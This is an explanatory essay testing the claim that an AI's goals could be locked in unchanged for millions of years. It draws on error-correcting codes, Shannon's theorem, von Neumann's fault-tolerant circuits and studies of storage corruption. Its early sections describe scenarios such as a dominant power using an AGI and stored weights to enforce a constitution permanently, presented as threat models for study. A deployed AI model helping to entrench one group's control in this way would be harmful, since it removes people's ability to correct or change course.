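# Precedents for preserving information unchanged over very long timescales

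## The claim that an AI's goals could be kept unchanged for millions of years

Archivists, engineers, biologists and historians of religious texts have all faced the problem of keeping information unchanged over very long periods. Records decay, copyists make mistakes, and later readers lose the language or understand the words differently. In recent years the problem has also come up in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that an advanced AI could keep the same goals for millions of years, because it is software, which computers can copy and repair almost without error. If they are right, whoever sets the AI's goals could shape the future for that long.

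In this debate, a goal is what a system's choices reliably aim at, which may differ from any written description of it. Drift is unintended change that accumulates over time in a stored record, its meaning or a system's goals. Lock-in occurs when some state of affairs, such as one set of ruling goals, becomes fixed for a very long time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the fullest version of the claim in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that people could build an AI system to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Given AGI, they claim, people could preserve very detailed specifications of values without losing any information. With enough investment, people could also build institutions out of AI systems that would, with high probability, pursue those values faithfully until something external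 stopped them or stopping was what those values required. Finally, they claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

This all concerns feasibility, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone would want to do it. They consider their arguments about preserving information and resisting outside disruption "solid". They are less sure that AI systems could be kept true to their goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because a society could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology altogether. They think there is at least a 20% probability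 that stability for a trillion years is feasible.

### How the storage argument works

Writing greatly increased how much a civilisation could remember. Finnveden and colleagues observe that the people who wrote the Bible, among others who could write, influence the present more than people who lived before them. But nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral dilemma created by a new technology, because, as Finnveden and colleagues put it, "They simply didn't record enough details of their views."

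To solve this problem, Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind. It could be a whole-brain emulation, a detailed copy of a particular human brain run as software, which later generations could question closely about its views. If emulation proves out of reach, an institution's founders could instead train a newly designed AI. It might spend a long time discussing with them how a concept should apply in difficult cases, and store extensive data about them to predict their answers to questions they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this would not work for every set of values, because some include an objection to being locked in and others prescribe ways of deciding that cannot stay stable for long.

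This step is unusual because the archive would preserve the reader as well as the text, whereas an ordinary archive keeps only the text and leaves the reading to whoever comes later.

A stored mind is a long string of digits, and digits can flip. The basic defence is redundancy, which means storing extra data to detect and correct errors. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit, each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping in a given month, and the flips are independent. At the end of the month, the computer resets all three copies to the majority value. This fails only if at least two copies flipped, which has about a three in a million chance of happening. With five copies, at least three must flip, and the chance falls to about one in a hundred million.

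The monthly reset matters as much as the extra copies, because without it the flips would accumulate until the majority was wrong. With it, the total risk grows only in proportion to the number of months, while each added pair of copies cuts the monthly risk by a large factor. A modest number of extra copies is therefore enough for a period of any length, as long as the errors stay independent and somebody keeps the machines running.

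Error-correcting codes provide this protection with less extra storage than plain copying, and they let a computer find and fix a limited number of errors. The noisy-channel theorem shows that, under certain assumptions about the noise, encoding a sufficiently long message in a small constant multiple of its original length can make the chance of error as low as one likes. Finnveden and colleagues also cite a calculation of the extra storage needed to preserve information for a billion years.

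A mind must compute to act, so they extend the point from storage to computation. An error at any step of a long calculation can carry forward into later steps. To prevent this, engineers could break the calculation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and feed the most common answer into the next part. Drawing on work that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, they estimate that a calculation with *w* steps, protected in this way, needs computation proportional to *w* log *w*. The logarithm grows very slowly, so lengthening a calculation from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the computation needed per step.

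The scheme depends on two assumptions. First, the information must be discrete, made of separate values such as 0 and 1, because a majority vote can't restore the exact value of a smoothly varying quantity. Nearly all AI systems already run on discrete numbers. Second, the errors must be reasonably independent. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that if a meteor hits a computer, no code inside it will save the data. A single event or flaw that damages many copies at once is called a common-cause failure, and adding copies in the same place does not protect against it.

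The proposed safeguard against accidents is for an institution to keep everything it needs at many sites across the Earth, and eventually in space, and to replace whatever is lost in an accident. Large accidents are rare, and people usually notice them, because the cause is visible (an earthquake, a dropped machine) or because the system stops working. To destroy the information, something would have to hit every site at nearly the same time. The remaining threats are worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action, whether by enemies or by the institution's own staff, who might decide that the old record needs improving.

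Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave an earlier and plainer version of the argument in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He drew on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, one of the three co-authors of the 2022 version. Karnofsky imagined that people could keep several copies of "any key thing" and use them to reverse any change, whatever its cause. His example was a simulated world of digital people that would reset itself whenever one of its key properties changed. This is a large extension of error correction, from repairing a file to repairing a society, and Karnofsky said he was far from confident in his thinking about lock-in.

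### MacAskill's version

The philosopher William MacAskill uses this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He is responding to people who think that, short of human extinction, the effects of present actions fade over time. He imagines a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how an AI model behaves, in several locations. It periodically reloads the original AGI to check whether the working systems, which continue to learn, still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this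 to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

MacAskill adds that death has always limited how long values last, but that digital minds need not die. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

MacAskill uses the storage argument in the same way as Finnveden and colleagues, but his idea of what persists is looser. The values he is concerned with include some that specify how they should be revised, and he thinks an early event could settle a society's course even if the society went on to change a great deal. That fits the definition he borrows from the 2022 report, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply. Lock-in in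 this sense does not require anything to stay exactly the same. Keeping one goal unaltered for a million years is a special case, and the argument from error correction applies most directly to it.

### What history can say about it

An obvious objection is that nothing like this has happened before. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about the far future, makes this argument in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* Human values differ from those of our fish ancestors, and medieval peasants might be horrified by modern ones. He thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that "this time is different", and that it would be very surprising if, out of all the life that has existed on Earth, people of the twenty-first century were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. He also sees reasons to think goals could be preserved. A digital mind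 could copy itself exactly or return to an earlier state, which humans cannot do. Goal preservation might also be like a hole on a golf course, where the ball wanders for a long time but tends to stay once it drops in. Overall, he leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard.

MacAskill in effect replies that past change is weak evidence about a future with different technology. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it still settles in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues go through the causes that ended past regimes, including invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and revolt, and argue that a sufficiently dominant institution run by AI could remove each of them.

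No one disputes that most things change or that no one has yet run an AI for a million years, so neither side settles much by pointing to these facts. Cases in which something did stay the same for a long time would be more useful evidence, because they show what preserving it required. Candidates include digital archives, inscriptions on durable materials, genes that bacteria and humans share, and scriptures that communities have copied or recited for many centuries. But "stayed the same" can mean several things, and a case that is impressive in one sense can be useless in another.

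### Four things that could stay the same

Suppose the founder of a lakeside town leaves a rule on a bronze plate: "No boat shall fish the lake in the cold months." Five hundred years later, a visitor asks whether the town has preserved the rule.

The visitor might mean either the record or the ability to read it. The record has survived if the plate is intact and every letter is legible. But if the founder's language has died out, the townspeople could be unable to understand even a perfect plate.

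Even if the townspeople can read the founder's words, they may disagree about the meaning. They could dispute whether a remote-controlled raft counts as a boat, or whether any cold months are left if the climate has warmed. The founder had no opinion on rafts, so two honest readers could reach opposite answers from the same words. Finally, the townspeople might agree on every point of interpretation and still fish all winter.

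Conduct can outlast the rest, so these do not each depend on the one before. The town could lose the plate and still leave the lake alone in winter out of habit, with no one remembering why. It could also keep both the plate and the habit while the reason changed from protecting the fish to honouring the founder. The two reasons would lead to different conduct if a disease of the fish ever made winter fishing a good idea.

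For an AI, the record is the file of weights, and the ability to read it depends on hardware and software that can still run that file. The meaning is how the system applies its goal to situations its makers never foresaw, and the conduct is what it does. Redundancy and error-correcting codes protect the record. They also help keep it readable if the institution preserves the software and some description of the machine. Storing a whole mind is an attempt to preserve the meaning by keeping the interpreter along with the text, which the Bible's writers could not do. Finnveden and colleagues are themselves cautious about conduct, since a running AI has to keep learning about the world and its goals might shift as it does. They would address this danger with resets, supervision and votes among many copies.

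Preserving a perfect copy of an AI's weights for millions of years would be an achievement, but it would not show that the AI's goal had lasted. The storage argument mostly supports the claim that the record can be preserved, while people care about whether the AI would still act on the same goal.

### How to judge a precedent

Any list of things that have lasted is also open to survivorship bias, which is judging how well things last by looking only at those that did. Suppose a thousand communities each write a founding text and vow never to alter it, and each text has a one in five hundred chance of lasting two thousand years by luck alone. About two will last. A historian who studies those two may find devoted copyists and strict rules and conclude that these explain the texts' survival, even though many of the other 998 communities also had devoted copyists.

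How much this matters depends on what the precedent is meant to show. A single text that survived intact is enough to show that such preservation is possible. Finnveden and colleagues make the stronger claim that the institutions they describe would keep to their values "with high probability". Supporting that kind of claim requires either some idea of how many similar attempts failed or an account of the mechanism good enough to predict success in advance. Such an account exists for error-correcting codes but is much harder to give for a scripture.

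Five questions help to keep the comparison honest.

1. What was preserved? The answer should name one or more of the four levels. Identical letters are weak evidence of identical meaning.

2. For how long? Years are only part of this. An engraved plate may sit untouched for a thousand years, while a gene passes through a fresh copying in every generation, and the gene has survived far more chances to go wrong.

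3. What corrected the errors? It might have been a computer comparing copies, a teacher interrupting a pupil, or the early death of organisms with a damaged gene. In some cases nothing did, and the object simply decayed slowly. Each kind of correction has its own blind spots, and some kinds need people who go on caring.

4. What changed anyway? In the town by the lake, a guardian who inspected the plate every year would have caught a scratched letter and missed a complete change in what people took the word "boat" to cover.

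5. How far does the case resemble an AI keeping a goal? The resemblance can fail in either direction. Software allows exact copies and a return to an earlier state, which no scribe or bacterium could manage. On the other hand, a scripture does not act, and a gene is not trying to apply anything to a world its makers never saw. An AI pursuing a goal for a million years would have to do both.

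## Error-correcting codes

The storage argument rests on error-correcting codes. They are the strongest precedent for the claim that a record could last for millions of years, because engineers can calculate their chance of success in advance. But the technique is only about 75 years old, so no one has seen a code protect anything for even a century. The very long durations are calculated, and the calculations are only as reliable as their assumptions about what can go wrong.

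### Correcting one flipped digit

The simplest code stores three copies of each digit and takes a majority vote. To store 1 0 1, a machine writes 111 000 111. If noise changes this to 111 010 111, the vote still recovers 1 0 1. If each digit flips independently with probability *p*, the vote gives the wrong digit with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or roughly 3*p*² when *p* is small. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is the three in a million mentioned earlier. The data take up three times as much space.

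Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a more efficient way to correct errors. The laboratories had two computers with 8,900 electrical relays between them, and two or three relays failed every day. The machines could detect these failures, which prevented wrong answers, but calculations often stopped on nights and weekends, when nobody was there to help. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) showed how a machine could find and correct a wrong digit by itself.

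His best-known code stores four digits of data in seven positions. The data go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check digits, and the machine chooses each check digit so that the number of 1s in a particular group of positions is even:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Each position belongs to the checks, numbered 1, 2 and 4, that add up to its own number. Position 5 belongs to checks 4 and 1, and position 6 belongs to checks 4 and 2. No two positions belong to the same combination of checks, so the combination that fails identifies the position of the flipped bit.

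Hamming's example is the number twelve, which is 1100 in binary. The digits 1, 1, 0, 0 go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The group for check 1 already contains two 1s, so position 1 gets a 0. The groups for checks 2 and 4 each contain one 1, so positions 2 and 4 each get a 1. The machine stores 0111100.

If position 5 flips, the result is 0111000. Checks 1 and 4 fail because each of their groups contains a single 1, and check 2 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 1 + 4 = 5, so the machine flips position 5 and recovers the original. The method also works when a check digit flips, because then only that check fails.

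Hamming's code uses seven digits to store four, where tripling would use twelve, and protects them nearly as well. If each digit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, Hamming's code fails about 21 times in a million, because there are 21 ways for two of the seven digits to flip. Tripling fails about 12 times in a million.

### When there are too many errors

Hamming's code can correct one flipped digit in a block of seven. Suppose the machine stores twelve as 0111100, and positions 5 and 6 both flip, giving 0111010. Checks 1 and 2 fail and check 4 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 3, so the machine flips position 3, which was correct. The result is 0101010, the valid code for two. Three of the seven digits are now wrong, but every check passes, so the machine will preserve the two from then on.

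The Hamming(7,4) code can correct one flipped digit, but when exactly two digits flip, the decoder always produces the wrong valid string. This is called miscorrection. Seven binary digits can form 128 different strings, of which 16 are valid. Each valid string has seven neighbours that differ from it by one flip, and no two valid strings share a neighbour, so together they account for all 16 × 8 = 128 strings. Every invalid string is therefore one flip from a valid one, and the decoder cannot distinguish a double flip from a single flip.

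Hamming added an eighth digit that makes the total number of 1s even. If two digits flip, the total stays even but some of the other checks fail. This can only happen with more than one error, so the machine can stop and report it. Three flips still look like a single error, so the machine corrects the wrong digit. In general, the number of errors a code can handle depends on the smallest number of digits by which any two valid strings differ. If that number is at least five, designers can use the code to correct two errors, to correct one and detect up to three, or to detect up to four and correct none.

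A code that always corrects will sometimes replace a damaged record with a false one that looks intact. Reserving some of the redundancy for detecting errors reduces this risk, but the code will then sometimes report damage it can't repair, and the owner will need another copy. For a record as important as an AI's goals, needing another copy seems much better than an unnoticed false correction.

### Shannon's theorem

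Both methods need more redundancy to make errors rarer. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that errors can be made vanishingly rare with limited redundancy, so the useful data need not shrink to a negligible share of what the machine stores.

Claude Shannon, who also worked at Bell Laboratories, proved that every channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. A channel is anything that carries a message and may corrupt it, such as a telephone line or a disk that someone writes today and reads next year. At any rate below the capacity, some code makes the chance of error as small as one likes, but no code can do this above the capacity.

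In symbols, the capacity is

C = max [ H(x) − H_y(x) ]

A channel's capacity C is the maximum of H(x) − H_y(x) over all possible ways of using the channel, where H(x) is the amount of information that goes in, in bits, and H_y(x) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. If a source produces information at a rate H ≤ C, then for any positive ε there is a code whose frequency of errors is below ε. If H > C, the remaining uncertainty is at least H − C whatever code is used.

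If each binary digit flips independently with probability *p*, the capacity per digit is

C = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Shannon's own example was a line carrying 1,000 binary digits per second, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. The line delivers 919 bits of information per second, rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If half the digits arrive wrong, the capacity is zero even though the other half are right, because the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

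A capacity of 0.919 means that a record exposed to 1% noise needs at least 9% more space than the data alone. By the theorem, 9% or slightly more is also enough, even if the owner tolerates only one error in a trillion.

Error-correcting codes work because the number of errors in a long string is predictable. Out of a million digits, each with an independent 1% chance of flipping, the number that flip will almost certainly be between 9,600 and 10,400. Noise therefore turns each stored string into one of a limited set of similar strings. If the valid strings differ from one another in enough digits, these sets hardly overlap, and a decoder can identify the original string. Shannon showed that randomly chosen sets of valid strings are good enough on average, so at least one set must be good enough. His proof didn't supply a practical code, and he remarked that, apart from trivial cases, nobody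 had described one that approached the theoretical limit. Finnveden and colleagues report that the best current codes come close to it.

Shannon added that the redundancy has to suit "the particular noise structure". A code built for scattered flipped digits may be useless against a failure that wipes out a whole row of them at once.

### Why records need refreshing

Shannon's theorem covers a message that passes through noise once, but a stored record is exposed to noise continuously, so its errors accumulate. Suppose a digit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day. After a billion years it will have flipped five or six times on average, and its chance of being wrong will differ from one half by less than one part in fifty thousand. Putting that probability into Shannon's formula gives a capacity of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so each digit of data would require more than four billion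 stored digits.

If a machine instead corrects the record every day, the record only has to survive one day of noise at a time. The chance that a given bit flips in that time is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the channel capacity is almost exactly one. Daily correction replaces one nearly useless channel with 365 billion nearly perfect ones, and a few copies are enough.

Refreshing is already routine in computer memory. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, studied the memory chips in most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. Three of the six server types had hardware that scanned the memory while it was idle and corrected single flipped digits before a second error could occur alongside them. It typically covered one gigabyte every 45 minutes. At that rate, one such device would take about 85 years to scan a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and a daily refresh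 would need about 31,000 devices working in parallel.

An error-corrected record lasts only while some process keeps reading and rewriting it. That process needs electricity, spare parts, and a person or machine to install them. Volatile digital memory loses its contents within moments of losing power, whereas an inscription in granite can survive a thousand years of neglect.

### Computing with faulty parts

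A majority vote needs a circuit to count the votes, and that circuit can also fail. This may seem to require a more reliable circuit to check the first, another to check that one, and so on without end. Von Neumann addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a series of lectures at the California Institute of Technology. The "organisms" of the title are circuits.

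His idea was to carry each signal on a whole bundle of wires and never to rely on any single one. After each step of the calculation, a layer of voters restores the bundle. In a simplified version, each wire in the new bundle takes the majority value of three wires picked at random from the old one. If a fraction *f* of the old wires are wrong and each voter fails with probability *e*, the fraction of wrong wires in the new bundle is

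*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*f*² − 2*f*³)

Suppose voters fail 1% of the time and 10% of the wires in a bundle are wrong. One round of voting reduces the fraction of wrong wires to 3.7%, a second to 1.4%, and a third to 1.1%, after which it stays just above 1%. The great majority of the wires remain right for as long as the voting continues, and widening the bundle rapidly reduces the probability that chance errors will make most of them wrong. If voters fail more than one time in six, however, they introduce errors faster than they remove them, and the fraction of wrong wires drifts to half.

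Taylor applied the same approach to storage, proving in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) that memories have a storage capacity much like the capacity of Shannon's channels. With a fixed amount of redundancy, a memory can hold information as reliably as one likes, even though the parts that correct errors are also unreliable. A companion paper, *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), extended the work to computation. It considered both parts that misfire at random from one use to the next and parts that break permanently and are replaced at regular intervals.

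Protecting a computation from errors takes more redundancy than protecting stored data. No fixed amount of redundancy is enough for every calculation, which is why Finnveden and colleagues use an estimate that contains a logarithm.

Gács (1986) pointed out that anything a computer holds while it works is decaying, so it "must be actively maintained" everywhere at once. A single processor that repairs one place at a time leaves the others to decay, and each place waits longer as the memory grows. Gács designed a row of simple identical machines that could together carry out arbitrarily long calculations reliably, even though each machine fails now and then.

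These results show that a system can be reliable as a whole even when every part is unreliable, including the parts that do the repairs. This answers one objection to the storage argument, that error correction only moves the problem to the corrector. The proofs assume that the parts fail mostly independently and that none fails too often.

### A petabyte for a billion years

The 2022 report cites a calculation from Finnveden's reply to a reader, who asked how much extra data a petabyte would need to keep the chance of any error over a billion years below 1%. Finnveden assumed that people would regularly use, service and replace the hardware, because error correction can't recover data from a disk whose magnetism has faded completely.

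He took his error rate, 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ errors per byte per month (about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day), from a reply on a programmers' forum about ordinary computer memory. In his scheme, the computer keeps several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, and a petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits.

With one copy, a bit is expected to flip 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5.5 times. The chance that it never flips is e^(−5.5), or about 0.4%.

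With three copies, a bit is lost only if two of its copies flip on the same day. The chance of that is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²² per day, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the billion years. A petabyte contains so many bits that about two million of them would still be wrong at the end.

With five copies, an error occurs only if at least three flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies, so the chance is about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³² per bit per day. Over a billion years and a petabyte of data, this comes to about 0.0001 expected errors, so the chance that every bit survives is about 99.99%.

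With any fixed number of copies, errors eventually become likely, but each added copy greatly lengthens the time that takes. Five copies would keep the petabyte intact for roughly ten trillion years on average, and seven would keep it intact about twenty billion times as long.

### The same sum with measured error rates

A forum reply about memory is a weak basis for a claim about a billion years, and the field data are worse. Schroeder and colleagues found between 25,000 and 70,000 errors per billion hours of operation for each megabit of memory. The lower figure works out at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per day, which is forty times the forum's rate. Keeping everything else the same, the expected number of wrong bits in the petabyte after a billion years becomes:

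| Copies of each bit | At the forum's rate | At Google's lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about half of all bits | about half of all bits |
| 3 | 2 million | 3 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00000001 |

Five copies are no longer enough, since the chance of having no errors falls to about 0.2%. Seven copies are ample even at the higher of the two Google rates, where the chance of any error is still below one in a million. With five copies, voting every hour instead of every day also works, cutting the expected number of errors from six to about 0.01. Finnveden chose a daily vote partly because very frequent resets might interfere with normal use and introduce errors of their own.

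An error rate forty times higher therefore requires two extra copies. The conclusion still holds despite this kind of mistake because each extra pair of copies multiplies the chance of failure by another very small number. Plain copying also uses far more storage than necessary. With daily refreshing at the Google rate, the theoretical minimum, by Shannon's formula, is about two extra digits for every hundred million digits of data.

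The Google data cast more doubt on the assumption that errors are independent. About 8% of the memory modules had a correctable error in a given year, and the worst fifth of those modules produced more than 94% of the errors. After a module had one error, its chance of another in the same month was between 13 and more than 90 times that of an average month, depending on the type of server. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most errors came from lasting physical defects, which they call hard errors, rather than from cosmic rays. *Cosmic Rays Don’t Strike Twice*, a later study covering nearly 300 terabyte-years of memory in several large systems, also attributed a large fraction of errors to hard faults.

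A defective cell can produce an error every time a program reads it, so a count of errors exaggerates how often new damage occurs, and the table is too pessimistic in that respect. But refreshing doesn't repair a defective cell, because it writes the right value back into a cell that can't hold it. Someone has to replace the module, as in Taylor's second model.

Because errors cluster, it also matters where the copies are. If 8% of modules produce all the errors, at equal rates, keeping all five copies of a bit in the same module raises the expected number of errors in the petabyte about 150-fold, from six to roughly 900. Spreading the copies over modules that fail independently keeps the number at six. Schroeder and colleagues found some correlation even between modules in the same machine, though a weaker one, so spreading the copies across machines would be better still. Hardware designers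 already adapt codes to clustered damage. Some of Google's servers used a code that could make up for the complete failure of one small chip, and Schroeder and colleagues thought this was probably why those servers had fewer uncorrectable errors.

Clustered failures within chips are therefore a solvable problem. Engineers can measure the clustering, separate the copies and design codes for it, as long as failures stop being related beyond some distance.

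### Events that strike every copy

Finnveden protects against larger accidents the same way he protects against flipped bits, with redundant copies. Suppose the owner keeps the petabyte at five sites, each site has a one in a thousand chance of losing its copy on any given day, and a replacement arrives within a day. The data is lost only if all five sites fail on the same day, which has a probability of (0.001)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years, the chance that at least one copy always exists is about 99.96%. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes. Finnveden grants that protecting all of a civilisation's data this way would be a heavy burden, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would take few resources.

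The exponent of five in that calculation depends entirely on the sites failing independently. Under Finnveden's assumptions, the five sites together lose a copy nearly twice a year. Suppose that one in a million of these losses comes from an event that also destroys the other four copies, such as a war or a faulty command sent to every site. Such an event would happen about 1.8 times per million years, so the chance of surviving a million years would be 16%, and the chance of surviving a billion years would be practically zero.

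If an event that destroys every copy has a probability *q* each year, the chance that the information survives *T* years is about e^(−*qT*). When *q* is one in a million and *T* is a million years, this is e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance doesn't depend on the number of copies, so a thousand would do no better than five. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, *q* would have to be no more than about one in a hundred million.

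Such a figure has to come from an argument about the causes of loss, because nobody can check it by observation. Digital storage has existed for about 75 years. Even if no event in that time had destroyed every copy of a carefully replicated record, the annual risk could still be as high as 4%. Confirming an annual risk of one in a hundred million by observation alone, with the usual 95% confidence, would take about 300 million years without such a loss.

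Refreshing can damage every copy at once, because the same software touches them all. If a faulty update made the refreshing program treat a damaged copy as correct, the program would overwrite all the good copies with the damage before anyone could notice. Keeping some copies offline, running independently written software at different sites and staggering any changes would lower this risk, but would also make the copies harder to keep in sync.

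The constant annual risk in these examples may be unfair to the lock-in argument, because the risk could fall over time. If it starts at one in a million a year and halves every thousand years, the record has about a 99.8% chance of lasting indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues expect a similar decline for an institution that spreads into space and faces no rivals. In that case, however, the institution's power and foresight keep the record safe. The mathematics of codes does not address whether such an institution would last, or whether one of its own leaders might order it to rewrite the record.

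### Errors that are not errors in the digits

Error-correcting codes are a nearly ideal precedent for protecting stored digits from random damage. The errors have known causes and measurable rates, and a few more copies are enough to make up for even a large mistake about those rates.

Shannon wrote that messages often have a meaning, but "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." An error-correcting code restores whatever someone stored, so if developers train an AI badly and then store its weights, the code will preserve those weights as accurately as it would have preserved good ones.

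The same holds for computation. Von Neumann's voters make sure that each step of a calculation comes out as the program specifies. But a running AI that learns is supposed to change, and some of the steps that change it might also change its goals. Suppose an AI correctly processes an argument and, as a result, comes to aim at something slightly different. If five sets of hardware run the calculation, all five will produce the same change and the vote will be unanimous. Since no digit is in error, the code will correct nothing, and the next refresh will protect the new weights.

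One safeguard that Finnveden and colleagues propose against this kind of drift is a vote among a large number of AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. Each would decide what the original values require, and the institution would follow the majority. If each system drifted at random, a modest number of voters would make a wrong verdict very unlikely, as with repeated copies. But systems descended from the same stored weights would probably have the same weaknesses, and an argument that persuaded one might well persuade most of the others, making the vote no safer than the judgment of a single system.

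## Digital archives in practice

Companies and libraries have kept large amounts of redundant, regularly checked data for several decades, and some have published what went wrong. Their experience is relevant to the calculations for error-correcting codes, which assume that someone notices damage before it accumulates and that copies fail independently.

### Damage that the hardware does not report

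A disk drive has its own error-correcting codes and normally reports a block of data that it can't read. In silent corruption, the drive returns wrong data without reporting an error. One cause is bugs in the internal software of the drive and its controller, which totals hundreds of thousands of lines. A bug can make the drive write a block in the wrong place, destroying whatever was there, or confirm a write that never reached the disk.

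Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2008) studied how often stored data become corrupted in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*. They used logs from tens of thousands of storage systems made by Network Appliance, covering 1.53 million disks over 41 months from January 2004. Next to every four-kilobyte block, these systems store a checksum, a short number computed from the data that almost always changes if the data change. At each read, the system recomputes the checksum and compares it with the stored one. About once every two weeks, it also reads through the disks to find mismatches, a process called scrubbing, and rebuilds any bad block from redundant data on other disks.

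The logs contained about 400,000 mismatches on 3,855 disks, which included 0.86% of the cheaper disks and 0.065% of the more expensive ones. The typical affected disk had three bad blocks, but one had 33,000, and the worst 1% of affected disks produced more than half of all the mismatches. A cheaper disk had a 0.66% chance of developing a bad block in its first 17 months, and about a 60% chance of developing more after the first.

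Errors also clustered across disks. In one system, 92 disks developed mismatches. If disks failed independently, the probability of this would be below one in a trillion. Bairavasundaram and colleagues suspected that a shared component, such as an adapter, was the cause. If every copy passes through the same faulty adapter, spreading the copies over many disks gives little protection against its errors.

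Scrubbing found 49% of the mismatches on the cheaper disks and 73% on the others. About 8% were found only while a system was already using its redundant data to rebuild a failed disk.

Checksums also miss some errors. If a drive confirms a write but leaves the old block in place, the old data still match their old checksum. The systems therefore record which file each block belongs to and check this whenever a program reads the file, but the scrub can't make that check. It can only detect that the data disagree with the parity, a redundant block computed from the data on several disks. It then recomputes the parity from the data. If the data were out of date and the parity was right, this erases the only remaining record of the correct version. Systems with two sets of parity can identify which part is wrong. Errors of this kind affected between a third and a tenth as many disks as checksum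 mismatches did.

A checksum can also be wrong if the processor computing it is faulty. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, described processors at Facebook that gave wrong results without triggering their own error reporting. The mistakes surfaced later as faults in applications, could destroy data, and could take engineers months to trace. After testing hundreds of thousands of machines, Dixit and colleagues concluded that better hardware and testing would not be enough without software that tolerates faults. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) reported from Google, in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, that defective computing chips of every type in data centres were getting past factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow.

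If a defective chip corrupts a record before computing its checksum, the checksum will match the corrupt record and no later scrub will detect the error. Repeating the calculation on other hardware, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, would reveal the error unless the other chips share the defect.

### Why checking can matter more than copying

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2005) presents a simple model of an archive that keeps two copies of its data. The archive can start repairing a visible fault, such as a dead drive, at once, but it can't repair a latent fault, such as a decayed block, until the damage is found. It loses data if the second copy fails before the first is repaired.

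When latent faults are the more common kind, the average time until the archive loses data is roughly

T = α × L² / (D + R)

Here L is the average time before a latent fault occurs, D is the average time to detect it, and R is the time to repair it. The factor α measures how independent the copies are. If α is 1, they fail independently. If α is 0.1, once one copy has failed, the other tends to fail ten times sooner than it otherwise would.

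Baker and colleagues applied the model to a high-quality disk of the time. The manufacturer's figures implied a visible failure about once in 160 years, and the researchers assumed that latent faults were five times as frequent, or one every 32 years. If nobody looks for latent faults, the model predicts that the archive will lose data after 32 years on average, with a 79% chance of loss within 50 years. If software checks the copies three times a year, it finds a latent fault after two months on average. The average time to loss then rises to 6,129 years, and the 50-year risk falls to 0.8%. With α at 0.1, the average time to loss is 613 years and the 50-year risk is 7.8%.

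The model overstates the risk to the unchecked archive a little, because it treats any fault that nobody looks for as fatal, even though the other copy may still be good. Suppose instead that the owner never checks any copies, but the archive survives if at least one is undamaged. Each copy has a 79% chance of hidden damage within 50 years, so with ten copies there is still about a 10% chance that all of them are damaged. The formula also understates the risk to the checked archive, because it ignores that either copy could fail first. Correcting for this doubles the risk from 0.8% to about 1.6%. Even so, the owner would need about eighteen unchecked copies to match two copies checked three times a year.

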